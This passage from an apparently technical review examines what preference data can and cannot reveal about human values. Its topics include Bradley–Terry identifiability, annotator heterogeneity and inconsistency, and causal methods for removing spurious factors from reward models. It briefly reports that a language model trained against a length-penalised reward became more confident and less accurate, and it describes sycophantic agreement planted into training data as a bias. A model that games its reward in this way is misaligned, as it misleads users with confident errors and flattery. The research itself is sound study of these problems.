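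Rewards of 102 and 101 also give a preference probability of 0.73. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant to every reward changes no preference. Judges normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. An observer can't tell from votes alone whether judges think both answers to a medical question are excellent or both are dangerous.

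The same gap exists in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on the votes without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain that the reward implied by this method includes a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out of every comparison. They also mistakenly describe Bradley–Terry rewards as scale-free. Doubling the rewards of two texts from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the probability of choosing the first from 0.73 to 0.88. The Bradley–Terry model sets the unit of reward by assuming the same amount of randomness in every choice.

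Rewards for responses to a single prompt can also have separate zeros. If judges compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, the gap between the two pairs is unknown. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), the rewards are identifiable if the comparisons connect all the items and one extra constraint sets the zero.

Even a perfect fit doesn't show that anyone's values lie behind the rewards. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model fits perfectly whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two sources. A developer could take winners from a strong language model and losers from a weak one, with no judge. The reward for a response would then be the log of the ratio between the strong model's probability of writing it and the weak model's. A response that the strong model writes three times as often as the weak one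 would get a reward of $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

### When noise varies between responses

Some responses divide opinion more than others. A risky joke may delight some judges and offend others, while a plain answer gets much the same reaction from everyone. To allow for this, a Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a spread $s$ (a standard deviation). The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

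$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard bell curve. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the probability is 0.76. If the means differ by 3 and both spreads are 3, it is still 0.76. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number never changes a vote, and neither does adding a constant to the means. The order of the means survives, since a response wins more than half the time exactly when its mean is higher.

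They propose a remedy that uses two anchors, which are fixed thresholds of quality. Besides the comparisons, the data now record whether each response is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it is above a high threshold $\tau_2$. The probability of passing threshold $k$ is $q_k=\Phi\big((r-\tau_k)/s\big)$. Writing $z_k$ for $\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, two equations give the two unknowns:

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

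Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 2 for "good". A response with mean 1 and spread 1 is acceptable 84% of the time, and so is one with mean 3 and spread 3. But the first is good only 16% of the time, and the second 63%. The anchors alone identify the mean and the spread, so removing the ambiguity requires no comparisons. The anchors would also give different prompts a common zero if "acceptable" meant the same thing for every prompt and to every judge.

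Fang and colleagues also prove that estimates of both functions converge to the truth as the data grow. Their bound on the error shrinks like $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the size of the smaller dataset (comparisons or anchors), $\alpha$ measures how smooth the functions are and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the model's representation of a text. If $\alpha=2$ and $d=1{,}000$, halving the bound takes $2^{502}$ times as much data. The bound is therefore of little practical use for language models unless the rewards depend on only a few dimensions.

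The experiments were more encouraging. In a simulation with known answers, the anchored model recovered both the mean and the spread. Fang and colleagues then trained reward models on four datasets in which judges often disagreed. When trained on one of these, MultiPref, the anchored models picked the better response in 78% to 82% of cases on a standard benchmark, compared with 72% for Bradley–Terry and 73% for a Gaussian model without anchors. On another benchmark, plain Bradley–Terry was the most accurate of the models trained on MultiPref, at 59%.

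However, the anchor labels in these tests came from an existing reward model and from language models used as judges, because the datasets had no human ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about good responses that was already in those models. The labels also came from applying thresholds to a single score for each response, so the spread they help to estimate may not measure how much people disagree.

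### Two populations with identical votes

Disagreement causes a different problem when the observer doesn't know who cast which vote. Suppose a friend asks for an opinion on her bad novel, and judges compare three replies: the blunt truth (A), a tactful version of the truth (B) and a flattering lie (C). In one population, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another, all six possible rankings are equally common. For simplicity, everyone votes exactly according to their ranking.

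| Question | Two opposed halves | All six rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| B or C? | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| A or C? | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Best of the three? | A 1/2, B 0, C 1/2 | A 1/3, B 1/3, C 1/3 |

Every pair of replies splits evenly in both populations. In the opposed population, the two halves disagree about every pair, and in the mixed population, each reply ranks above any other in three of the six rankings. A Bradley–Terry model would therefore give all three replies the same reward in both populations, although the tactful reply is nobody's first choice in the opposed population and the first choice of a third of people in the mixed one.

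If people also choose the best of the three, their choices determine the share of people with each ranking. Anyone who chooses B over C, but not B from all three, must rank A first, B second and C third. The share with that ranking is therefore the share who choose B over C minus the share who choose B from all three. This is $1/2-0=1/2$ in the opposed population and $1/2-1/3=1/6$ in the mixed one. Similar subtractions give the share with every other ranking.

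Linking each person's votes would also distinguish the opposed population from the mixed one. In the opposed population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the mixed population only a third do.

With a fourth option, even choices from every possible menu can leave the rankings undetermined. Suppose half of a population ranks four replies A, B, C, D and half ranks them B, A, D, C. If the halves swapped their rankings of C and D, the rankings would be A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, but the share choosing each reply would stay the same for every menu. The choices therefore don't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

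### Noise, division or no opinion

An even vote can also come from a population with no lasting disagreement. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe each comparison by three quantities. The average lean $\mu$ runs from −1 to 1. Persistent disagreement $\tau$ is the variance between people in how they lean. The third quantity, $\alpha$, is the probability that a judge would abstain or call a tie if the form allowed it. They assume that such judges, when forced to choose, pick either text with equal probability.

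Anonymous votes determine only $\mu$. The other two can take any non-negative values that satisfy

$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

If 70% of judges vote for a response, $\mu$ is 0.4, but $\alpha$ can be anything up to 0.6 and $\tau$ anything up to 0.84. An even vote could mean that everyone is undecided in the same noisy way ($\tau=\alpha=0$), that the population is split into two firm camps ($\tau=1$), or that nobody has a preference ($\alpha=1$).

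Asking the same person twice helps separate these cases. Two different people disagree half the time in all three. A person from a firm camp gives the same answer both times, while someone who is undecided or has no preference changes their answer half the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the rate of disagreement across people and the rate within one person is always $\tau/2$. Letting judges abstain reveals $\alpha$, and the two kinds of data determine all three quantities only when combined. Their experiments use simulated data made to match the theory.

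The proof assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent once we know what type of person she is. Real judges may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would look like a firm preference. We also can't use repeats and abstentions to distinguish the two populations judging the novel, because everyone in both has a firm preference about every pair. Each comparison therefore has $\mu=0$, $\tau=1$ and $\alpha=0$ in both populations.

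### What three-way choices can reveal

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) study people who weigh known features of a response differently. A person's reward for a response is $\beta\cdot\psi$, where $\psi$ lists the response's features and $\beta$ lists the person's weights. If half the people have weights $\beta$ and the other half have $-\beta$, every pairwise vote splits evenly, whatever $\beta$ is.

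The same problem arises with uneven splits. Suppose 60% of people favour honesty and 40% dislike it equally strongly. Their votes look exactly like those of a population in which 20% favour it and 80% don't care. Opposite weights cancel, so from one vote per anonymous person we can learn only how many more people hold a set of weights than hold the opposite set.

With three options, the opposing preferences no longer cancel. Suppose one reply has an honesty score of 2 and the other two score 0, and half the judges weight honesty at 1 and half at −1. Choice probabilities are proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, so judges who favor honesty choose the honest reply 79% of the time and those who disfavor it choose it 6% of the time, for an average of about 43%. Judges indifferent to honesty would choose it 33% of the time.

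Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and others that makes this general. A single choice among at least three options from each of infinitely many people identifies the whole distribution of weights, under some conditions:

- The features must vary freely in every direction around zero.
- They must be unrelated to the weights of the people who see them.
- Extreme weights must not be too common.

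The observer also has to know the features and the form of the reward. This extra structure is why the reward can be identified under the theorem but not from the four unrestricted rankings.

The paper also shows that pairwise votes are enough if each person answers many sufficiently different questions, although its subtitle refers to the "necessity" of three-way preferences. Ten features require at least ten such questions, and in practice a person would have to answer many more, because each question has to yield a probability and one answer isn't enough to estimate it.

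The test of this idea used simulated users, each with one of three personalities, who each made one choice between phrases. Two equally common personalities had exactly opposite weights. Learning from three-way choices gave 58% accuracy in predicting the preferences of each of those two groups, compared with 52% and 55% for pairwise choices. Accuracy for the third group fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Three options helped a little, but accuracy stayed well below the 71% to 77% reached with the true groups known and much more data.

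### Finding groups of people

Another way to limit the possibilities is to assume that there are only a few types of people. Tang (2020), in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, considers two types, each with its own weight for every option, who choose from menus of any size. When the two types are equally common, choices from menus of two and three options always determine both sets of weights, a result Tang credits to Chierichetti and colleagues. If one type is more common and there are only three options in total, the choices may not determine the weights. Tang proves that with three or more options, such failures occur only on a set of measure zero, so weights picked at random would almost never produce one.

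*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) uses the same standard, called generic identifiability, for two types observed only through pairwise votes. But values aren't picked at random, and a society divided over a moral question might come close to one of the exceptional cases for pairwise votes, in which two equal camps have exactly opposite rewards. Near an exceptional case, recovery may be possible in theory but require an enormous number of votes.

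A single menu reveals less. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) prove that the share of people of each type is generically identifiable from one menu exactly when every type can be matched to a different option that it might choose. Ten types therefore need at least ten options, and a vote between two texts can't reveal the shares of three types. Checking this condition requires knowing only which options each type might choose, but computing the shares also requires each type's choice probabilities. If those are unknown, an even split between texts A and B could come from two equal groups that always choose opposite texts, or from any mix of types that choose each text half the time.

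### Pooling people who disagree

A developer might settle for knowing the population's average reward, without knowing who wants what. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous comparisons can't provide even that. Suppose 70% of judges prefer A to B by a reward difference of 1, and 30% prefer B by 5. A gets 51% of the votes, though the average reward favours B by 0.8. If the minority preferred B by 10, the average would favour B by 2.3, but A would still get 51% because the minority was already nearly certain to vote for B.

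Averaging also assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everyone. But choices alone don't separate how much a person cares from how consistently she chooses, so a consistent judge seems to care more than an inconsistent one, even if the observer knows who made each choice.

Sometimes no single set of rewards fits the pooled votes. If a third of people rank three texts A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Fitting each of these votes requires a reward difference of $\log 2$. The differences around the cycle should add up to zero, but they add up to $3\log 2$. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same vote shares to show that a more detailed representation of texts can make the problem worse. A crude representation may hide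 the cycle by treating A and C as the same text, while a finer one reveals it. In the paper's experiments, which included three real preference datasets, a representation of intermediate size often gave the best fit.

Training still produces a reward from such votes. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this reward is the closest fit to the votes, weighted by how often judges compare each pair. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the texts get equal rewards. If they hardly ever compare C with A, the model fits the votes on the other two pairs and gives A a reward nearly $2\log 2$ higher than C's. It then predicts that almost 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would not correct this.

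### Do judges have preferences to recover?

So far we have assumed that every judge has a stable reward for each text. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of research in psychology and survey methods to argue that many judgements used to train language models may not express stable preferences. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions varied almost randomly when interviewers asked again months later. Later research showed that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they choose differently when the same outcome is described as "90% survival" or "10% mortality".

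Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts are. Both datasets use 100-point scales. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, though the requests differed mainly in wording.

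The researchers classified 44 cases in PRISM in which a person had given identical content clearly different scores. They attributed 57% to the person having no real preference and 32% to the person forming one on the spot. These percentages describe only cases selected for inconsistency, so they don't show that most ratings reflect no real preference. In PluriHarms, 71% of ratings of equivalent prompts stayed within 15 points of each other. Ratings can also drift because people use the scale differently from day to day, which wouldn't necessarily change which of two texts they prefer.

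The inconsistency may not average out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the judges gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent judges reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But a judge who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link.

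Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable where one response is clearly better, and less stable for contested or unfamiliar questions about values. They also accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. But they object to treating all variation as a sign of weak or task-dependent preferences, since some people have no preference to measure and others respond to wording that a model shouldn't learn from. Judges can also pass every test of consistency without sharing a standard, for example if one always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive".

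If preferences depend on how the question is worded, there may be no single reward to identify. Suppose a judge chooses the honest reply 90% of the time when the question mentions trust and 30% of the time when it mentions kindness. The reward difference is 2.2 with the first wording and −0.8 with the second. A dataset that uses both wordings equally gives 0.4, and one that mentions trust three times as often gives 1.1. Each number is identifiable from its own dataset, but the last two depend on how often the developer uses each wording. An observer could try to identify the judge's reward under each wording, or report the range from −0.8 to 2.2. Repeating a question in the same words wouldn't reveal this dependence, because the judge could answer consistently each time, so repeated questions need to vary the wording.

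## Has causal representation learning recovered what annotators value?

Annotators' votes can show how much they prefer one text to another, but not why. A feature like length or flattery is called a spurious factor if it predicts their votes without being what they value. Researchers have used causal representation learning to separate spurious factors from other factors, and can now make a reward model largely ignore a bias they planted in the data. They haven't yet shown that what remains is what the annotators value.

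### Texts as treatments

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Katarzyna Kobalczyk and Mihaela van der Schaar treat preference data like the results of a medical trial. The treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is the reader's vote. Each person has a vote that she would give for every possible pair, but the observer sees only her votes on the pairs she read. Three assumptions make those votes informative about the others:

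- The recorded vote is the one she would give for that pair.
- Which texts she sees is unrelated to her preferences.
- Every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

The last assumption fails for text because almost everything a language model writes is new. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead assume that the reward depends on the text only through a limited set of hidden features, and that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. An observer can then predict votes on a new essay from votes on earlier essays with the same features.

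They constructed two cases in which this goes wrong. In one, truthfulness and instruction-following are correlated. They computed votes from a reward that gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following a weight of ¾. If the two features were always equal, a response that scored 4 on both would get a reward of 4 even if the weights were swapped. They varied the correlation in the training data from 0 to 0.9. As it rose, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on similar test data, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on test data where the features were negatively correlated. The correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback, the full dataset they drew on. Because even 0.9 is not a perfect correlation, they describe the drop in accuracy as a result of too little informative data, not a failure of identifiability.

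In the other case, people judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves. Medical experts, for example, may ask about obscure conditions and also like answers full of jargon. The observer then can't tell whether people in general want jargon on such topics or only experts do. To test this, the researchers used a dataset in which some labellers asked for help and judged helpfulness, while others tried to provoke harmful replies and judged harmlessness. They trained three reward models, each told the labeller's objective. When the objective always matched the type of prompt in training, all three did well on familiar combinations. But their accuracy was just under 55% on new combinations, such as predicting which reply to a provocative prompt a judge of helpfulness would prefer.

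Mixing the prompts helped, and so did training the model to discard information that revealed the labeller's objective. But the votes for the missing combinations were synthetic, and real datasets seldom record each labeller's objective.

### Removing a bias that someone has named

Ng and colleagues prove two theorems about separating spurious factors from the rest. The first assumes that we observe a surrogate, or stand-in, for the spurious attribute, such as a text's length or the presence of a flattering phrase. It uses the surrogate as an auxiliary variable to recover the factors that don't shift with it, whereas most of the earlier theorems recover factors that shift with a label.

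The text must be an invertible function of the hidden factors, which may influence one another. The spurious factors depend on the surrogate, and the remaining factors, $Z_C$, are independent of it. The main assumption is that the probability of every event involving the spurious factors differs between at least two values of the surrogate. Under these assumptions, $Z_C$ is subspace identifiable.

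The proof uses the fact that the recovered group must also be independent of the surrogate. If the group contained any flattery, some event defined by the group would involve flattery, and by assumption that event's probability would change with the surrogate.

Ng and colleagues state that two values of the surrogate can be enough, but they aren't in a very simple case. Suppose flattery follows a bell curve with variance 1, with mean 0 in texts without a certain phrase and mean 1 in texts with it. Honesty is independent of both. Flattery lies between 0 and 1 in 34% of texts of either kind, so the assumption fails. A false explanation also fits the data. The quantity

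$$\text{honesty} + (\text{flattery} - 0.5)^2$$

has the same distribution with and without the phrase, because the two bell curves are mirror images around 0.5. An observer could take it for the unbiased factor and, by combining it with flattery, still account for every text. A third kind of text, with mean flattery 2, would expose this particular mistake. But if the factors are continuous, no finite number of surrogate values can meet the assumption exactly, because some event about flattery will always be equally likely under all of them. A surrogate with a continuous range of values could meet it.

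The theorem also excludes anything that varies with the surrogate, whether or not people value it. If the surrogate is length and thorough answers tend to be longer, it excludes thoroughness along with padding.

### Planted biases

CARD, the method built on this theorem, uses an autoencoder to compress each text into two groups of numbers, with a penalty on dependence between the first group and the surrogate. A reward model then learns from people's comparisons using only the first group.

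Ng and colleagues first tested CARD on simulated data with a two-valued surrogate. They measured how well the recovered group predicted the true one and vice versa, and found an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. They attribute the gap to imperfect training and limited data, though an ambiguity like the one in the flattery example could also contribute.

They then added biases to real text. For sycophancy, they used questions in which the user suggests an answer. They added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred responses where the user was correct, and to 20% of the rejected responses where the user was wrong. Agreement was therefore correlated with correctness in training, and the test sets weakened that correlation to varying degrees. For concept bias, they used shoe reviews in which positive reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size, and the test sets changed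 or reversed this pattern. The table gives each method's accuracy on its worst test set. CRM is an earlier method that penalizes dependence on a known spurious feature.

| Reward model | Sycophancy | Concept bias |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| CRM | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Plain | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

CARD resists the planted biases better than the plain model, although 0.60 is not far above guessing. Discarding the spurious factors may explain only a small part of the gain. With both groups of numbers from the shoe reviews, the reward model's worst-case accuracy was already 0.55, and with the spurious group alone it was 0.53. Most of the improvement over 0.31 therefore came from using the autoencoder's representation. Discarding the spurious group did reduce a separate measure of bias, from 0.42 to 0.15.

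The preferred response in these tests was the correct answer to a question or the correct label for a review. The tests therefore measure whether a reward model can ignore a distraction when the right answer is known, not whether it has recovered anyone's values.

### What all annotators have in common

The second theorem does without a surrogate and relies on differences between annotators. Each annotator $k$ gives a text the score

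$$R_k = w_k \cdot z + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $z$ lists the hidden factors, $w_k$ lists the annotator's weights and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. An annotator who ignores a factor gives it a weight of zero. Under the theorem's assumptions, the factors to which every annotator gives some weight are subspace identifiable.

Ng and colleagues illustrate this with two annotators and five factors. The first annotator uses factors 1 to 4 and the second uses factors 3 to 5. Suppose the factors are, in order, length, flattery, honesty, kindness and layout, so the annotators share honesty and kindness. The observer looks for an explanation in which each annotator uses as few factors as possible. If a rival explanation replaces honesty with the sum of honesty and layout, the first annotator, who doesn't care about layout, needs a weight on layout to cancel it out. She then uses five factors instead of four,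 so the observer can reject this explanation. Replacing honesty with the sum of honesty and kindness adds no factors for either annotator, so the two shared factors may stay mixed.

The example shows what the theorem recovers, but it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Two annotators supply only two numbers per text, which can't determine five factors. The theorem requires as many linearly independent lists of weights as there are factors, and therefore at least five annotators. Even five would not be enough, because the sparsest explanation of their ratings would then be that each annotator responds to a single factor, her own taste, which no other annotator shares.

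Another assumption rules that out by requiring the weights of annotators who use the same factors to cover a continuous range. No finite panel strictly satisfies this, so the theorem assumes an unlimited number of annotators. A panel much larger than the number of factors would presumably be enough in practice, since five factors can't represent 100 private tastes. The theorem also assumes numerical scores, while developers usually collect comparisons. Ng and colleagues did not test the theorem, as all their experiments used a known surrogate.

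### From shared to valued

A corollary gives two further conditions under which the shared factors are exactly the non-spurious ones, the factors people really care about. Every annotator's score must depend on every non-spurious factor, and no spurious factor may influence all the annotators.

Both conditions are doubtful for values. If everyone enjoys flattery, flattery is a shared factor, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that the method couldn't distinguish it from a genuine one. Universal weaknesses are plausible, since a liking for agreement or confident prose may be about as widespread as a concern for honesty.

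Conversely, a single annotator can remove a value from the list by giving it no weight. Suppose each annotator independently has a 99% chance of giving honesty some weight. The chance that all 500 annotators on a panel do so is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. An annotator who scores at random gives no weight to anything, so one such person would leave the panel with no shared factors. Developers could count a factor as shared if 90% of annotators use it. That would keep honesty on the list, but it would also admit any bias that affects nine people in ten.

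The criterion also ignores the direction of a preference. If half the annotators want more religious language and the other half want less, it counts as a shared feature because all of them give it some weight, even though they want opposite things. The theorem recovers the features that everyone responds to, but people can respond to a feature without valuing it.

Recovering values is difficult partly because a factor can be spurious in two ways. Flattery may accompany good answers in a dataset without affecting the judges, which an observer can discover from texts that have one without the other. But if flattery does sway the judges, it is a real cause of their votes, and a causal analysis should identify it as one. It still isn't one of their values, because they would reject its influence if they noticed it, but the votes don't show this. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*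 (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with an AI model as the judge. If the judge is biased towards long responses and there are no unbiased human labels, collecting more judgements only makes the biased estimate more precise.

A known surrogate avoids this problem only because someone has already decided that flattery doesn't count, and the theorem shows how to carry out that decision.

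### Learning the split from votes alone

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without either surrogates or information about annotators. Their method, CausalRM, compresses a language model's representation of a prompt and response into 128 numbers meant to hold the causes of people's preferences and 512 meant to hold everything else. It computes the reward from the first group only. A second predictor is trained to predict the votes from the other group, and that group is trained to make the predictor fail. Training also requires that the original representation can be reconstructed from the two groups together, and further penalties limit how much information each group carries.

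An appendix proves that the causal factors are identifiable up to an invertible transformation under these assumptions:

- The representation is an invertible mixture of causal and spurious factors.
- The data come from several environments, which differ only in how the spurious factors arise.
- The reward depends only on the causal factors, in the same way in every environment.
- Every event that involves the spurious factors changes in probability between some pair of environments.
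- The learned causal group is independent of the environment.
- The true causal factors contain just enough information to predict the reward, and the learned group contains at least enough.

This resembles the theorem about surrogates, with environments in place of surrogate values, and it has the same difficulty when there are finitely many environments. A bigger problem is that CausalRM's training objective doesn't use environments, so nothing in it makes the learned group independent of them.

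The objective may even work against the intended split, because it sorts factors by whether they predict votes, and spurious factors by definition predict them. For example, if longer answers win more often in the training data, length predicts votes, so the second predictor pushes length out of the non-causal group. Reconstructing the representation encourages the model to keep length somewhere, and the only place left is the group that determines the reward.

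CausalRM did better in experiments than this would suggest. On dialogue data, it chose the preferred response in 72.3% of cases on familiar test sets and 62.3% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 71.1% and 60.7% for the best competing method. The gains on mathematics were similar, at 1.8 and 2.6 percentage points. The average reward CausalRM gave to mathematical solutions also hardly varied with their length.

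The researchers also planted a bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones. On familiar test sets with the phrase added at random, this reduced a standard reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by only 1.7. The limits on information seem important, because without them CausalRM's accuracy in this test fell from 70.6% to 46.0%, while removing the second predictor reduced it only to 67.3%. A stock phrase may be easy to remove by limiting information, but a bias that runs through the whole text might not be.

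In the most direct causal test, Yang and colleagues replaced the final answer in a correct math solution with a wrong one and changed nothing else. CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for a standard reward model. When they replaced a wrong answer with the right one, the reward rose in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the standard model. These edits work because a single number makes the answer right or wrong. An equivalent test for honesty would need pairs of texts that differ in honesty and in nothing else a reader might notice, and someone would have to decide which text was more honest.

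### When a bias moves elsewhere

Even a reward model that passes tests like these may have replaced one bias with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model against a reward model with a penalty for length. As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the responses also became more confident, and the model's accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had caused neither change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who relied on those questions, or who checked only length, would have counted the penalty as a success.

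Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test texts can reliably show whether a bias has been removed or moved elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every text. A fixed test measures how the reward model scores existing texts, but a language model trained against that reward model writes new ones. Which of the reward model's weaknesses this training finds depends partly on the starting language model. In their proof, four starting models lead to four different outcomes, ranging from real success to harm, while every test score stays the same.

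An evaluator can distinguish the outcomes by comparing what language models write after training with the original reward and after training with the corrected one. The evaluator must measure the true reward of those texts and track every other spurious feature that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported all of this. They also note that preference data alone don't fully determine which features are spurious, so evaluators need other information to decide which ones to track.

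By this standard, the evidence for CARD is incomplete, because it consists of scores on fixed tests. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, trained language models with CausalRM as the reward model. These models' accuracy on mathematics problems was 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points higher than that of models trained with the best rival, which is good evidence that CausalRM provides a better reward for mathematics. For dialogue, another AI model picked the better response, and it may share biases with the people whose votes trained CausalRM.

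### Values and style that always coincide

CARD and CausalRM change how a reward model learns. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) instead tested what ordinary language models infer when a value and a style preference explain someone's choices equally well. For example, the models saw a user always choose options that avoided harm and used formal language over options that promoted justice and used informal language. They then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal option that avoided harm or a formal one that promoted justice.

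The benchmark uses eleven values, six from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and five from Schwartz's theory. Its score is the share of predictions that follow the value. Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 0.30, and all nine scored below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Telling them to look for the underlying value raised the average to 0.33, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. The score varied by value, from 0.51 when the user favoured tradition to well below 0.30 for some others.

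The score was about 0.30 whether the models were given five, 20 or 40 examples. There was no reason to expect it to rise, because "prefers avoiding harm" and "prefers formal language" predict the same choice in every example. The benchmark therefore measures which explanation the models tend to give when the data fit both. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later ones may tend to give the other explanation, but greater ability wouldn't make the examples any more informative.

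It is also unclear whether 0.30 is a bad score. When people were told which value a user held, they predicted the matching choice in 91% of trials, and when told which values and styles a pair of options contained, they matched these to the right options in 98%. This shows that the options express the intended values, but neither check asked people to infer a value from a series of choices, so there is no human score for comparison. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict that a user will choose by value. Some people care more about tone than about which of two worthy principles an assistant puts first.

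A user's stated reasons could distinguish between explanations that fit her choices equally well. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) compared methods trained on 200 to 2,000 preferences in experiments with simulated robots. Methods that used only the preferences soon stopped improving, which the paper attributes to their growing reliance on spurious features. A method that also used people's stated reasons kept improving with more data.

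An annotator swayed by a flattering text answer will probably say she chose it because it was more accurate. She would then be wrong about what caused her vote, but she might still value accuracy. She might also cite accuracy only because it is the respectable thing to say, and her votes alone can't show which is true.

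## How well do values read from text match values measured in other ways?

Researchers can compare an estimate of someone's values from their text with a second measure, such as that person's questionnaire answers or a record of their behavior. If the two agree more than they would by chance, the text contains some information about whatever the second measure tracks. The estimate is still not the value itself, and a different estimate might agree with the second measure just as well.

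In the lying example, the share of texts that condemn lying equals care multiplied by occasions. If care and occasions vary independently across writers, and by equal amounts on a logarithmic scale, then on that scale the share has a correlation of 0.71 with care. That would be a very strong result in most of the studies below, but the share has the same correlation with occasions.

Low agreement is also ambiguous, because questionnaires contain errors too. Suppose two measures track the same thing, but each also contains unrelated noise. If their reliabilities, meaning the fractions of their variation that are not noise, are $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, their expected correlation is only $\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$.

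### Counting value words

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked 767 people to write one essay about the values that guide their lives and another about everything they had done in the past week. They also had them complete the Schwartz Value Survey, which scores people on each of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers grouped words that tended to occur together into 16 themes for the values essays, such as faith, honesty and work, and 27 for the behaviour essays, such as chores and gaming.

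The value themes and the questionnaire agreed only weakly, far less than two measures of the same thing should. The value themes predicted behaviour better. They had correlations of at least 0.1, positive or negative, with 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, while the questionnaire had correlations that large with only six. Chance would produce about two such correlations among the 432 pairs of themes, so it can't explain the difference.

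The match between people's values essays and their behaviour essays might come from shared wording. The same person wrote both, and someone who likes to mention God in one may mention church in the other, while an equally devout but more reserved writer mentions neither. Boyd and colleagues say that the behaviour essays corresponded closely to people's answers on a separate checklist of recent activities. That makes shared wording less of a concern, but the checklist was also self-reported. The problem is worse in their second study, of 130,828 Facebook users, because they counted value words and behaviour words in the same status updates. They removed words that appeared in both lists, but a writer's general habits could still affect both counts.

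Researchers later built the Personal Values Dictionary, which sorts more than 1,000 words by Schwartz's ten values. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* (Fischer, Karl and colleagues, 2022) summarizes how the dictionary's scores compared with questionnaire scores. In essays about the writers' own values, the two scores for the same value correlated significantly for seven of the ten values, at 0.12 to 0.31. In Facebook posts, they did so for six, at 0.10 to 0.16. Even a correlation of 0.31 means one measure accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other.

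Word counts for power, conformity and security didn't match people's scores on those values in either kind of text. On Facebook, people who used more security words scored no higher on security (a correlation of 0.02) but slightly higher on self-direction (0.14). The dictionary counts "safe" and "danger" as security words whatever the writer is saying about them, so a complaint about excessive safety rules counts towards security.

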